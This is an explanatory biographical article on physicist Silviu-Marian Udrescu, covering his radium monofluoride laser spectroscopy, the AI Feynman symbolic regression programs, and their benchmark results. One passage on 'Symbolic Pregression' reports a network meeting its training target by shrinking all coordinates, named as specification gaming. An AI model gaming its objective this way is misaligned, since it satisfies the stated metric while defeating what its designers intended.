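# Silviu-Marian Udrescu, physicist and co-author of AI Feynman

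## Who is Silviu-Marian Udrescu, and what does the public record show?

Silviu-Marian Udrescu is a physicist who has used lasers to study radioactive molecules, mainly radium monofluoride (RaF), a short-lived molecule of one radium and one fluorine atom. Udrescu earned a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for this work. Udrescu has also published in artificial intelligence, as first author of the papers on AI Feynman, a computer program that searches a table of data for the formula behind it.

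Udrescu worked with an MIT professor in each of his two fields. Max Tegmark, his co-author on AI Feynman, is a physicist who moved from cosmology into AI research and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Ronald F. Garcia Ruiz, his doctoral adviser, leads a group that studies atomic nuclei by shining lasers on radioactive atoms and molecules.

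### Symbolic regression, neural networks and interpretability

The task that AI Feynman automates is much older than computers. In 1601 Johannes Kepler gained access to the best tables of planetary orbits then in existence. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Feynman*, open with what came next: four years of work and about 40 failed attempts to fit the Mars data to various ovals, before Kepler discovered that the orbit was an ellipse. In modern notation the answer is

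r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

Here r is the distance from Mars to the Sun, and θ is the angle Mars has swept out around the Sun since its closest approach. The number a sets the size of the orbit, and the eccentricity e sets how far the orbit departs from a circle.

Kepler had to find the shape of this formula as well as the values of a and e. If he had known the shape from the start, he would have needed only ordinary regression, which scientists in every field do daily. Symbolic regression means searching for the whole formula that fits a table of data, not only its numerical coefficients. In Udrescu and Tegmark's setup, each row of the table holds input values x₁, …, xₙ and an output y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), where f is unknown. The program has to find a formula for f, sometimes from data that contain measurement error.

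Finding the right formula is hard because there are so many candidates. A formula can be written as a string of symbols, and an alphabet of 15 symbols allows 225 strings of length two and about 577 billion of length ten. Many of those strings are not valid formulas, but Udrescu and Tegmark point out that a program that tried every formula in order of length might still need longer than the age of the universe to reach the right one. AI Feynman shortens the search by using a neural network to find ways to break a hard problem into easier ones.

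A neural network is a flexible function with many adjustable numbers. A computer trains it by changing those numbers a little at a time until the outputs come close to the data. The network in AI Feynman is small by today's standards. It has six internal layers, three with 128 units and three with 64, for a total of roughly 50,000 adjustable numbers. A network of that size could probably reproduce Kepler's Mars data well and give good distances for angles between the recorded ones, but nobody could tell from reading its numbers that the orbit is an ellipse.

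Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its output, and Kepler's formula is much more interpretable than the network. At θ = 0, the formula gives the closest distance, a(1 − e), and at 180 degrees it gives the farthest, a(1 + e). If e shrinks to zero, the orbit becomes a circle. Anyone can check these results with a pencil and then try the same formula on Jupiter.

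Writing a model as a formula helps only when the formula is reasonably short, because one with several hundred terms would be little easier to read than a network. A readable formula also doesn't necessarily explain the pattern it describes. Kepler could state the elliptical shape of planetary orbits exactly, but no one could explain it until Newton developed his law of gravitation.

### The doctorate and its adviser

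Udrescu's MIT physics PhD thesis, *Radioactive Atoms and Molecules for Fundamental Physics* (2024), describes a series of experiments built on laser spectroscopy, which measures the energy levels of atoms or molecules by finding which laser frequencies they absorb. MIT's library dates the thesis September 2024 and lists only Ronald F. Garcia Ruiz as adviser. The abstract covers the RaF measurements, a planned experiment with molecules in an ion trap, and early results from a method for very short-lived nuclei. It does not mention AI Feynman or symbolic regression.

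The catalogue entry for Udrescu (2024) includes an ORCID number, 0000-0002-1989-576X. ORCID is a registry that assigns these numbers to distinguish researchers with similar names in databases.

Someone who knows Udrescu only through AI Feynman could easily mistake Tegmark for the doctoral adviser. The first paper has two authors, both MIT physicists. Tegmark is listed last, where the head of a research group often appears, and is the corresponding author, who receives readers' questions. The program's test data was on Tegmark's MIT web pages, and the paper contains the word "supervision".

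In the statement of contributions near the end of the AI Feynman paper, Udrescu and Tegmark credit Tegmark alone with the concept, supervision and project management. They list the remaining work as shared: designing the method, programming, running the validation experiments, preparing and analysing the data, and writing the manuscript. They don't say how they divided the shared tasks, so it would be a mistake to credit either of them with a particular part of the code.

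Tegmark supervised Udrescu's work on AI Feynman, and Garcia Ruiz advised the PhD. Supervision here means overseeing one research project, whereas a doctoral adviser guides a student's thesis and answers to the university for it. Graduate students sometimes write papers with one professor while taking their degree under another.

Private foundations and funds, including the Foundational Questions Institute, the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, paid for AI Feynman. The US Department of Energy helped pay for the RaF experiments.

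### Affiliations by date

Much of the public record of Udrescu's years at MIT comes from author affiliations on papers and the title pages of talks, listed below in order.

- April 2020: Udrescu and Tegmark publish the first AI Feynman paper in the journal *Science Advances*. Their addresses are MIT's Department of Physics and its Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, which studies natural and artificial intelligence and which the two thank for its hospitality. The address line also includes Theiss Research, in La Jolla, California, without tying it to either author.
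- 2020: Udrescu and five co-authors publish AI Feynman 2.0, the successor program, at NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. The Institute for AI and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), a centre based at MIT that brings physicists and AI researchers together, now appears as an affiliation.
- September 2021: On the opening slide of a talk about RaF, Udrescu (2021), in *Spectroscopy of RaF Molecules for Fundamental Physics*, signs as a PhD student at MIT.
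- 2022: Garcia Ruiz (2022), in *Fundamental Physics Research with Radioactive Atoms & Molecules*, introduces the members of the group and includes Udrescu among its graduate students.
- November 2023: Wilkins, Udrescu and colleagues (2023), in *Observation of the distribution of nuclear magnetization in a molecule*, release their measurements of RaF. Udrescu's only address on the paper is MIT's Department of Physics.
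- May 2024: The US Department of Energy's *Precision Measurements of Radioactive Molecules for Fundamental Physics*, a public summary of research that the department funds, places Udrescu at MIT.
- October 2024: Udrescu (2024), in *Precision spectroscopy studies of radioactive molecules for fundamental physics*, speaks at an American Physical Society meeting in Boston, again with MIT as the affiliation.

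None of these documents gives the date Udrescu arrived at MIT. The earliest one that uses the words "PhD student" is the September 2021 talk, which came after both AI Feynman papers were out. No reliable public source lists a degree from before MIT or the university that awarded it.

Udrescu seems to have continued working on machine learning throughout the doctorate, later applying it to nuclei. A computer-science bibliography's page on *Silviu-Marian Udrescu* has entries from 2019 to 2024. Besides the work with Tegmark, it lists a 2023 paper that applies machine learning to the spectroscopy of exotic isotopes and a 2024 paper on discovering models of the nucleus through symbolic machine learning. Automatic listings can mix up people who share a name, but the subjects here closely match the rest of the record.

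### Collaborators

Udrescu's collaborators fall into two groups with little in common. In AI, his constant collaborator is Tegmark. The two thanked Andrew Tan and Tailin Wu for comments on the first AI Feynman paper, and Tan and Wu later became co-authors of AI Feynman 2.0. Tan also belonged to IAIFI and organised its journal club.

Experiments on radioactive molecules need far more people. The RaF paper of 2023 has 36 authors, from universities and laboratories in Europe, North America and Asia, and the measurements took place at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The authors include Garcia Ruiz and Alex Brinson, a fellow graduate student in the MIT group, but not Tegmark. According to MIT Physics' *Ronald Fernando Garcia Ruiz*, Udrescu's adviser was an undergraduate at the Universidad Nacional de Colombia and held a doctoral scholarship at KU Leuven in Belgium,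 which took part in the RaF experiment.

Shane Wilkins, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT when the group made the measurements, is the most important of Udrescu's co-authors on the laser work. The paper lists Wilkins first but notes that Wilkins and Udrescu contributed equally, so news reports have described their roles differently. MIT News' *With a new molecule-based method, physicists peer inside an atom's nucleus* describes Wilkins as lead author and Udrescu as a co-author, while Physics World's *Physicists use a radioactive molecule's own electrons to probe its internal structure* describes them as co-leaders of the study, which better fits the note on equal contributions.

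### After the doctorate

No reliable public source names a post that Udrescu has held since finishing the PhD. In January 2025, the slides for *Radioactive Atoms and Molecules as Quantum Sensors for Nuclear Physics* (Garcia Ruiz, 2025) still showed Udrescu with the MIT group, in connection with both RaF and NEPTUNE, a project that aims to measure the weak nuclear force in trapped molecules. Udrescu probably still had some link with the group, but the slides do not establish a postdoctoral appointment, since speakers often leave recent graduates on slides that credit their work.

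The RaF paper appeared in the journal *Science* on 23 October 2025. MIT News identified Udrescu only by degree, as "PhD '24". Live Science's *For the first time, physicists peer inside the nucleus of a molecule* calls Udrescu "a physicist at MIT", but this is weak evidence of where Udrescu worked that autumn, because the article describes Wilkins the same way and Wilkins had already left MIT. A day after the paper came out, FRIB's *Paper in 'Science' spotlights how precise measurements open a range of opportunities* (2025) introduced Wilkins as an associate professor at Michigan State University, which runs FRIB, a laboratory for rare isotopes. The Live Science journalist may have taken both affiliations from the work at MIT.

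In December 2025, Physics World reported Wilkins's move to Michigan State but gave no new position for Udrescu. The paper's address line doesn't establish Udrescu's current position, because authors normally give the institution where they did the research. IAIFI lists Udrescu among its alumni. The list gives current jobs for many of them, at companies such as Microsoft and the trading firm Jump Trading, but in August 2025 it gave none for Udrescu.

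## How did AI Feynman find formulas, and how well did it work?

Trying every formula in order of length soon becomes hopeless, because an alphabet of s symbols allows sⁿ strings of length n. Each extra symbol in the answer multiplies the work by s. Take the momentum of a fast-moving particle in Einstein's theory of relativity:

p = m₀v / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here m₀ is the particle's mass at rest, v is its speed and c is the speed of light. Udrescu and Tegmark write formulas in a notation that puts each operation after the things it acts on, so it needs no brackets. In that notation the momentum formula is the 14-symbol string `mv*1vv*cc*/-R/`, where R stands for square root. An alphabet of 15 symbols allows about 29 million billion strings of that length. A computer checking a million every second would need roughly 900 years to check them all, while AI Feynman found the formula in 13 seconds.

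Using a smaller set of symbols doesn't help much, because it makes formulas longer. AI Feynman instead saves time by using features that physics formulas tend to share. Their quantities have units, they vary smoothly, and they usually combine a few elementary functions or low-degree polynomials. Many also have symmetries, or split into parts with no variables in common. Physicists still disagree about why these features are so common, but the program can use them without an explanation.

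### The algorithm step by step

The first step is dimensional analysis, which uses the rule that both sides of an equation must have the same units. The program stores the units of each variable as five whole numbers, the powers of metre, second, kilogram, kelvin and volt. These numbers form the columns of a matrix M, and the units of the output form a vector b. Solving Mp = b gives the powers p for a product of inputs that has the same units as the output. The program divides the output by that product. It then solves Mu = 0 to find combinations of inputs whose units cancel, and these become the new variables. The momentum formula has three inputs but only one combination without units, a = v/c. Dividing the momentum by m₀v leaves 1/√(1 − a²), which takes seven symbols instead of 14, and there are only about 170 million strings of that length.

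Next the program tries to fit a polynomial of each degree from 0 to 4. This is quick because the computer can find the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations.

If no polynomial fits, the program turns to brute force. It generates valid strings in order of length, using three different alphabets in turn, and works out any constant that multiplies the whole formula or is added to it. A wrong formula can sometimes fit by luck, so among the candidates that are accurate enough the program picks the one with the smallest description length:

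DL = log₂ N + λ log₂ [max(1, ε/10⁻¹⁵)]

N is the formula's position in the list of strings tried, so the first term grows with complexity. The second grows with the typical error ε. Udrescu and Tegmark set the weight λ to the square root of the number of data points, a choice that favours simpler formulas.

When these methods fail, the program trains a neural network to estimate the unknown function at points that are not in the table. For each problem, it trains the network on 80% of 100,000 data points and uses the rest to measure its error, which was between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the typical output.

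One use for these estimates is the test for translational symmetry, the property of a function that depends on two variables only through their difference. If f has this property, adding the same amount to both variables leaves the output unchanged:

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁ + a, x₂ + a)

The program can't check this from the table alone, because if one row has two inputs that differ by 1.61803, there is usually no other row with exactly that difference. It therefore compares the network's outputs before and after the shift. If they agree to within seven times the network's error, it replaces the two variables with their difference. It uses similar tests to check whether a sum, product or ratio could replace a pair of variables.

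The program also tests for separability. Suppose that f(x₁, x₂) is really a product g(x₁)h(x₂). Then for any constants c₁ and c₂ where f is not zero,

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

This is because the right-hand side is g(x₁)h(c₂)g(c₁)h(x₂) divided by g(c₁)h(c₂), and the factors containing constants cancel, leaving g(x₁)h(x₂). The test needs the function's value at (x₁, c₂) and (c₁, x₂) for every row of the table. The table almost never contains those points, so the network supplies the values. Udrescu and Tegmark use the average of each variable as its constant and accept the split if the two sides differ by less than ten times the network's error. A matching test for sums replaces multiplication and division with addition and subtraction. With more than two variables, the program tries every way of dividing them into two groups.

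Each successful test produces a simpler table, which goes back to the start of the program. After solving the first factor of a product, the program divides the original data by it, so that not all of the network's errors carry over to the second factor. The program can also set two inputs equal and solve that easier case first, or it can transform the output. For example, squaring the distance between two points removes the square root from the formula and leaves a polynomial.

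### Newton's law of gravitation

Udrescu and Tegmark illustrate the method with the gravitational force between two masses:

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)²]

The table has nine input columns: the gravitational constant G, two masses and six coordinates. Dimensional analysis reduces them to six variables without units. One is the mass ratio a = m₂/m₁. The other five are the remaining coordinates divided by x₁, namely b = x₂/x₁, c = y₂/x₁, d = y₁/x₁, e = z₂/x₁ and f = z₁/x₁. The program also divides the force by Gm₁²/x₁², so the unknown function is now

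a / [(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²]

The network then reveals two translational symmetries. The function depends on c and d only through g = c − d, and on e and f only through h = e − f. Four variables remain: a, b, g and h. (The x coordinates have no symmetry left to find, because dimensional analysis has already merged them into b.)

The separability test splits off the mass ratio, leaving one factor that depends only on a and another that depends on b, g and h. The first factor is just a, a polynomial of degree one. The second is not a polynomial, but its inverse is:

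(b − 1)² + g² + h²

The polynomial fit solves both, and putting the pieces back together gives Newton's law. The whole process took about 100 minutes. Without dimensional analysis the program could still find the law, but it had to use the network's tests six times, mostly to combine variables one pair at a time.

### Results against Eureqa

To test the program, Udrescu and Tegmark built the Feynman Symbolic Regression Database, which contains 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and 20 harder ones from other well-known textbooks. They compared AI Feynman with Eureqa, a commercial program that they considered the best competitor. Eureqa uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate formulas and repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones. Each program had up to two hours of computing time per equation.

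AI Feynman solved all 100 of the Feynman equations and Eureqa solved 71. Eureqa's figure comes from the equation-by-equation results, which show 29 failures; the paper's conclusion incorrectly gives 68%. Without dimensional analysis, AI Feynman solved 93. This may be the fairer number to compare with Eureqa's, since the description of the Eureqa runs doesn't mention units.

None of these scores is a clean test, because Udrescu and Tegmark had used the same 100 equations to improve the program and tune its settings. They acknowledge this and call the 100 a training set, a point *SynPAT* (Srivastava, Lenchner and colleagues, 2025) repeats in its review of the field. The 20 harder equations were the real test, because Udrescu and Tegmark selected them only after fixing the settings. AI Feynman solved 18 of them (90%), including Kepler's ellipse, and Eureqa solved three (15%). The sample is small,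 but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

A further test used formulas from an earlier paper that a reviewer had suggested, most of them arbitrary combinations of elementary functions with no connection to physics. AI Feynman's lead was much smaller on this test (66.7% against 48.9%). Udrescu and Tegmark explain that such formulas usually lack the symmetries and separability that the network is used to detect.

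When AI Feynman removes a variable, it has almost certainly moved closer to the answer. A genetic algorithm finds better and better approximations, but it may get permanently stuck on a formula that is quite accurate but has the wrong form. It may also discard parts of the right formula before they can combine, because they are useless on their own.

### Data, noise and two failures

Most of the 100 equations needed only ten data points, because polynomial fitting or brute force could solve them without the network. Equations that needed the network required between a hundred and a million points. Newton's law of gravitation required a million, although the published tables have 100,000 rows each, according to the paper.

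Noise was a more serious limit. Udrescu and Tegmark added random errors to the output column and increased them tenfold at a time until the program failed. The program still found most equations with errors of one part in 10,000, and almost half with errors of 1%. It could not find the gravitation law when errors exceeded one part in 100,000, and most measurements are far less precise than that. Udrescu and Tegmark left tests with noisy input columns and real measurements for later work.

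AI Feynman failed on two of the harder equations because it couldn't break them into simpler parts. One gave the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves. Dimensional analysis reduced it to −32a²(1 + a)/(5b⁵), and the separability test should then have split it into a part with a and a part with b. But the fifth power made the outputs vary so widely that the neural network was not accurate enough to pass the test. The program then had to rely on brute force, which would have taken about two years.

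The other was a force law from John David Jackson's textbook on electrodynamics. After dimensional analysis it became

a − a / [4πb(1 − a²)²]

Brute force would have needed about 100 times the age of the universe to find this formula. Much of the difficulty came from notation, since 4π alone takes seven symbols. Udrescu and Tegmark thought fairly small changes would fix both failures. For this one, they suggested using units that would remove the 4π and adding a single symbol for squaring.

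### The database as a benchmark

The Feynman database soon became a standard test for other programs. It is free to download, comes with the correct answers, and contains equations that physicists use. But the data are synthetic, and for most equations Udrescu and Tegmark drew every input at random between 1 and 5, whatever it represented.

Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022) identify several problems with the database in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*. The speed of light is fixed at about 300 million metres per second, but the database treats it as a variable that ranges from 1 to 5. Ignoring real values also makes different laws look the same. Friction is a coefficient times a force, and the force on a charge is the charge times an electric field, so both tables contain two columns of numbers between 1 and 5 and a third column with their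 product. About a quarter of the problems have at least one such duplicate. The tables also contain only the variables that appear in the answer, whereas scientists often record quantities that turn out not to matter.

Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt all 120 problems with realistic ranges and fixed constants, and made a second version of each with one to three irrelevant columns. They tested eight programs, including AI Feynman 2.0 and PySR, a free program that evolves several populations of formulas at once. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each program found the right formula.

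| Problems | AI Feynman 2.0 | PySR | AI Feynman 2.0, irrelevant columns added | PySR, irrelevant columns added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (30) | 30.0 | 60.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Medium (40) | 2.5 | 30.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Hard (50) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are for the successor program, run under another group's time limits, so they don't contradict the 2020 results. But they suggest that a high score on the original database is weak evidence of how well a program would perform on laboratory data.

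Language models bring a different problem, because they may have memorized the answers. *LLM-SR* (2024), which introduced a method for finding equations with language models, checked for this by running the method on the Feynman problems. The method often reached a very small error on its first attempt, which looks more like recall than a search through data. AI Feynman contains no language model, so the concern applies to newer programs tested on its database.

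Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) responded with *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems designed to make recall less useful. For 111 of them, they rearranged Feynman equations so that a former input becomes the output. The other 128 add invented terms to known models from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The best score was 31.5% on the rearranged equations and 28.1% on the others. These scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now, because Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, all far weaker than the models of late 2026. Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-4o, while *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 for greater accuracy and reports single-digit percentages for the methods it compares.

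### Which methods lead in 2025 and 2026

SRBench, a 2021 comparison of 14 symbolic regression programs, included the Feynman equations. AI Feynman had the highest rate of exact solutions on noise-free data, at 55.8%, and held that record for several years. According to *Vitrify Exact Learning* (Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan, 2026), its rate fell to 33.1%, 13.0% and 0.7% at the benchmark's three levels of noise.

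Newer programs have overtaken AI Feynman on clean data. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026), Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues recovered all 120 equations exactly, with a median time of six minutes on a single processor core. Their program builds on AI Feynman's idea of splitting a problem with symmetry and separability tests. The main change is a more accurate neural network. Ibata and colleagues found that ordinary networks are too inaccurate for these tests, which causes programs to miss real splits and accept false ones. On the Feynman equations, their network's typical error was about 2,100 times smaller than an ordinary network's. Udrescu and Tegmark had named more accurate networks as a priority in 2020.

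Irwin and colleagues' program looks for a differential equation that the unknown function satisfies, then solves it. It found 108 of the 120 equations, against 69 for the best of the eight other programs they ran. They did not run the one by Ibata and colleagues. Irwin and colleagues knew the test problems while they were building their program, as AI Feynman's developers did with its first 100 equations. The program does badly with noisy data, solving fewer than 1% of SRBench's Feynman problems at every noise level, and they recommend ordinary symbolic regression for observed data.

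The ranking changes again when the data are noisy. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) introduces RASR, a neural network trained in advance to propose formulas. With 10% noise, RASR solved 65.0% of a set of 14 problems about systems that change over time, and the next best program solved 41.4%. At that noise level, AI Feynman's formulas did worse on average than always predicting the mean.

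Scientists who want a general tool mostly use programs based on genetic algorithms. *AutoSINDy* (2026) describes one of these, PySR, as widely used and cites a benchmark in which PySR recovered the correct form of all nine systems tested. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that many researchers regard another, Operon, as the state of the art. In the broadest recent comparison, *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues ran 25 methods, not including AI Feynman, on 24 datasets and found that none was best on all of them.

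Their results also show that finding formulas in real data remains hard. Half of the data sets came from well-known scientific relationships, many of them with the original measurements, and the 25 methods recovered only one established law, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and their pulsation period. One data set had six rows of Kepler's data on planetary orbits. The closest any program came to Kepler's law was a formula with a hyperbolic tangent, which fitted the six points almost perfectly. The benchmark had rescaled all the variables beforehand, which makes a simple power law harder to recognise, but many other formulas would also fit six points.

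Udrescu and Tegmark ended their 2020 paper by looking forward to the day when a computer, like Kepler, would discover a useful and previously unknown physics formula through symbolic regression. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Unveils Finite-volume Energy Shifts in Three-body System*, have a candidate. Physicists who simulate particles in a small box need to know how the size of the box, L, changes the energy E. For three particles with short-range forces, PySR found a formula that agrees with existing theory in two limiting cases. For long-range forces, where conventional theory had not supplied a formula, it found

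E = A₁ + A₂ e^(−A₃L) / L^(9/4)

A₁, A₂ and A₃ are constants fitted to the data. The formula describes simulations of a simplified system, and nobody has yet derived the power 9/4 from theory the way Newton derived Kepler's ellipse.

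## What did the later papers with Tegmark add, and what do they say about AI risk?

The first AI Feynman tested each possible simplification against a fixed error limit, and it could merge variables only by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) called this approach, which two of the six had developed, "unprincipled and ad hoc". Their new program finds structure by measuring how a neural network's output changes with its inputs, and it keeps a range of candidate formulas instead of accepting or rejecting each one.

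### Finding structure from gradients

The gradient of a function lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. Suppose the unknown function has the form

f(x, y, z) = g[h(x, y), z]

so that x and y matter only through a single quantity h. The chain rule of calculus then gives

∂f/∂x = g₁ ∂h/∂x and ∂f/∂y = g₁ ∂h/∂y

where g₁ is the rate at which g changes with h. Dividing one by the other removes g₁:

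(∂f/∂x) / (∂f/∂y) = (∂h/∂x) / (∂h/∂y)

The right-hand side does not contain z. Changing z can make both rates larger or smaller, but it can't change their ratio.

For example, if f = z(x² + y²), the rates of change with respect to x and y at x = 3 and y = 4 are 6 and 8 when z = 1, and 12 and 16 when z = 2, so the ratio stays at 3 to 4. For f = xz + y, the rates are 1 and 1 when z = 1 but 2 and 1 when z = 2, so that function cannot have the form g[h(x, y), z].

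The program holds x and y fixed, takes values of z from other rows of the table, and calculates the rates from the network. It then scores how much their direction varies, where zero means no variation. It repeats this for every group of up to three variables and picks the group with the lowest typical score. The program can therefore detect that h exists before finding its formula, and it starts the slow search for that formula only if h exists.

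One test equation combined four velocities under special relativity. In units where the speed of light is 1, two velocities combine as (v₁ + v₂)/(1 + v₁v₂). The program found that the first two velocities appeared only in this combination and replaced them with one variable. It did the same with that variable and the third velocity, then solved the remaining two-variable problem by brute force.

A similar test looks for a sum inside another function, f(x, y) = F[g(x) + h(y)]. If f has this form, the ratio of its rates of change with x and y is g′(x)/h′(y), so the program can check whether the ratio splits into a function of x alone divided by a function of y alone. For (x⁴ + y⁴)^(1/4), the ratio is x³/y³, and integrating x³ and y³ gives back the fourth powers.

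### Keeping a range of formulas

AI Feynman 2.0 keeps a Pareto frontier, the set of formulas for which no other candidate is both simpler and more accurate. It measures complexity and accuracy in bits. A formula that uses n different symbols a total of k times has a complexity of k log₂ n bits, plus the complexity of any numbers in it. An integer m adds log₂(1 + |m|) bits.

The classical formula for kinetic energy, mv²/2, becomes m × v × v / 2. It uses four different symbols (m, v, × and /) a total of six times, and contains the number 2. Its description length is therefore

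6 log₂ 4 + log₂ 3 ≈ 12 + 1.6 = 13.6 bits

The program measures inaccuracy by the average description length of the errors. An error of 1 takes about 30 bits to describe and an error of 1,000 about 40, whereas least-squares fitting would give the larger error a million times the weight. A few bad data points therefore distort the fit much less. Udrescu and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting ax³/(e^(x/b) − 1) to data with outliers. The correct value of both a and b was 1. Least squares gave 0.89 and 1.056, and the new measure recovered the correct values.

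Given data on how kinetic energy depends on mass, velocity and the speed of light, the program returned a frontier of four formulas. They included mv²/2 and Einstein's more accurate formula, mc²[1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1]. Between them was one that no physicist would recognise:

mc²[1/cos(v/c) − 1]

This has no known physical meaning. It is on the frontier because it is close to Einstein's formula at low speeds and takes fewer bits to write.

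When the program joins two parts of a formula, it combines every candidate for one part with every candidate for the other, then discards the combinations that are off the frontier. It also saves time in the brute-force search by checking each candidate one data point at a time and dropping it once its average error is ten standard deviations worse than that of the best formula so far. That cutoff is one of a few fixed limits that remain. Another is in the test for sums inside another function.

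Later work by Aldeia and colleagues gives some support to the idea of a frontier. They compared the frontiers from 25 other programs with accepted scientific laws, and for almost every problem they found no formula that was both simpler and more accurate than the accepted one. A program that finds the law is therefore unlikely to discard it. Choosing the law from the frontier is harder, because when measurements are noisy, a longer formula may be more accurate only because it fits the noise.

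### Results and independent tests

Udrescu and colleagues tested how well the new program handled noise by adding random errors to the outputs of the 100 Feynman equations. It recovered 73 of them at a noise level of 0.1, whereas the first program had recovered none above 0.01. It could recover the law of gravitation with errors 100 times larger than before. Eight equations showed no improvement.

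They also chose twelve new equations before testing either program on them, including formulas for electrical circuits and for adding velocities. The new program solved each of the twelve within two hours, and the old one solved five. This comparison favours the new program, because Udrescu and colleagues picked equations with the kinds of structure it looks for. They also tried the new program on the 17 equations the old one had failed to solve, and it solved four. On the database's 20 harder equations it scored 90%, the same as the old program's published result.

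One of the twelve answers was clearer than the original formula. The equation had four terms, three of them with two square roots each, and the program returned

w = cos(arccos x + arccos y + arccos z)

The two are equivalent for the data in the test, but only the second makes it obvious that the formula adds three angles.

The last test was on probability distributions, where the data are random samples and there is no output column to fit. The program first trains a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that reshapes the samples into a bell curve. To estimate the probability density at a point, the program sends the point through the network, takes the height of the bell curve where the point lands, and corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around it. It then looks for a formula that fits these estimates. It found the formulas for eight of ten distributions,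 using between 100 and 100,000 samples, while the old program found seven.

Both failures involved distributions for the electron in a hydrogen atom. In one, the program returned cos(cos θ) instead of the correct cos² θ. After scaling and shifting, these differ by at most about 0.02, and the wrong one is shorter in the program's notation. Udrescu and colleagues argue that noise usually makes their program miss a formula rather than return a false one, but here an imprecise estimate produced a false one.

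The best-known independent test is SRBench, a 2021 comparison in which AI Feynman led on clean data but fell to 0.7% at the highest noise level. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021) used 252 problems in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, some of them real-world data with no known formula. According to the benchmark's web page, Cava Lab's *SRBench*, they ran AI Feynman 2.0, so both results are for the successor to the original program.

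SRBench's highest noise level is also 0.1, yet 0.7% is far below 73 out of 100. Part of the reason may be that 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing in both tests. Udrescu and colleagues describe adding errors of that size to the output but don't mention scaling them, and an error of 0.1 would be slight for an equation with outputs in the hundreds. They also tested on equations that had helped shape the first program. For someone with noisy data from a new problem, SRBench's result is the safer guide.

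*Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (2025) reports the same weakness under a looser standard that counts any formula with a very close fit as a success. It lists AI Feynman as one of two programs whose accuracy drops significantly as noise increases. The paper promotes a competitor, Brush, but its finding agrees with SRBench's.

AI Feynman also did poorly when Matsubara and colleagues added irrelevant columns to the data, closely fitting two of the 30 easy problems and none of the other 90. A program called DSR closely fitted 23 of the easy problems but found the correct formula for only three, so a close fit is weak evidence of the right formula.

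AI Feynman 2.0 is missing from SRBench's current list of methods, and Cava Lab gives no reason. Aldeia and colleagues had to fix bugs in most of the programs they evaluated and found that few developers still maintained their code. That may be why AI Feynman 2.0 is missing, but nobody has confirmed it.

### Finding the law of motion in a video

Symbolic regression starts from a table, so someone must first decide which quantities to put in it. For example, Kepler would need only two numbers from a million-pixel photograph of the night sky, the coordinates of Mars in the image. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *Symbolic Pregression*, tried to automate this first step, which they call "pregression".

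Udrescu and Tegmark made synthetic videos of a rocket moving across a fixed background. Each frame had 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. The program uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which the first compresses each frame into a few numbers and the second rebuilds the frame from them. A third network predicts the next frame's compressed numbers from those of the previous two frames, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the rocket is moving.

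Many sets of coordinates give equally accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone is not enough to find the simplest. If the rocket's horizontal and vertical positions work, so does any reversible scrambling of them, but the law of motion becomes more complicated. Training tends to produce a scrambled version because there are so many more of them. Udrescu and Tegmark call this the Alexander principle, after a child of one of them who enjoyed obeying requests in the most complicated way possible. They solved the problem by penalising complicated motion during training.

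The network also reduced its prediction errors by shrinking all the coordinates to almost nothing. Udrescu and Tegmark stopped this by measuring each error relative to the distance between one frame and the next. AI safety researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets its stated target in a way its designers didn't intend, as this network did. Udrescu and Tegmark treat the shrinking as a technical obstacle and draw no wider conclusion from it.

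The rocket's position needs only two coordinates, but training with two failed. At the start of training, the network maps the set of all possible rocket images onto a plane in folds, like a crumpled towel on the floor. To remove a fold, it would have to move one path of the rocket through another. Different images would then briefly share the same coordinates, and the fold stays in place because training penalizes the second network for failing to rebuild those images correctly.

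More dimensions give the surface room to unfold. A theorem from knot theory states that a d-dimensional object cannot be knotted in n dimensions if

n > 3(1 + d)/2

A shoelace is one-dimensional, so it can't be knotted in four-dimensional space. The set of rocket images is two-dimensional, so n, the number of dimensions of the space, must be greater than 4.5. Udrescu and Tegmark therefore trained the network with five dimensions. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, and kept only the top two directions, which together accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

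AI Feynman then searched for a formula that gives the rocket's acceleration from its position and velocity. Each of the five kinds of motion had its own network and so its own coordinates. Udrescu and Tegmark matched these up and chose the shift, rotation and scale that made the five laws shortest in total. Here v is velocity:

| Motion | Acceleration along x | Acceleration along y |
|---|---|---|
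| No force | 0 | 0 |
| Gravity | −1 | −1 |
| Magnetic field | v_y/3 | −v_x/3 |
| Spring-like force | −4x/9 | −y/9 |
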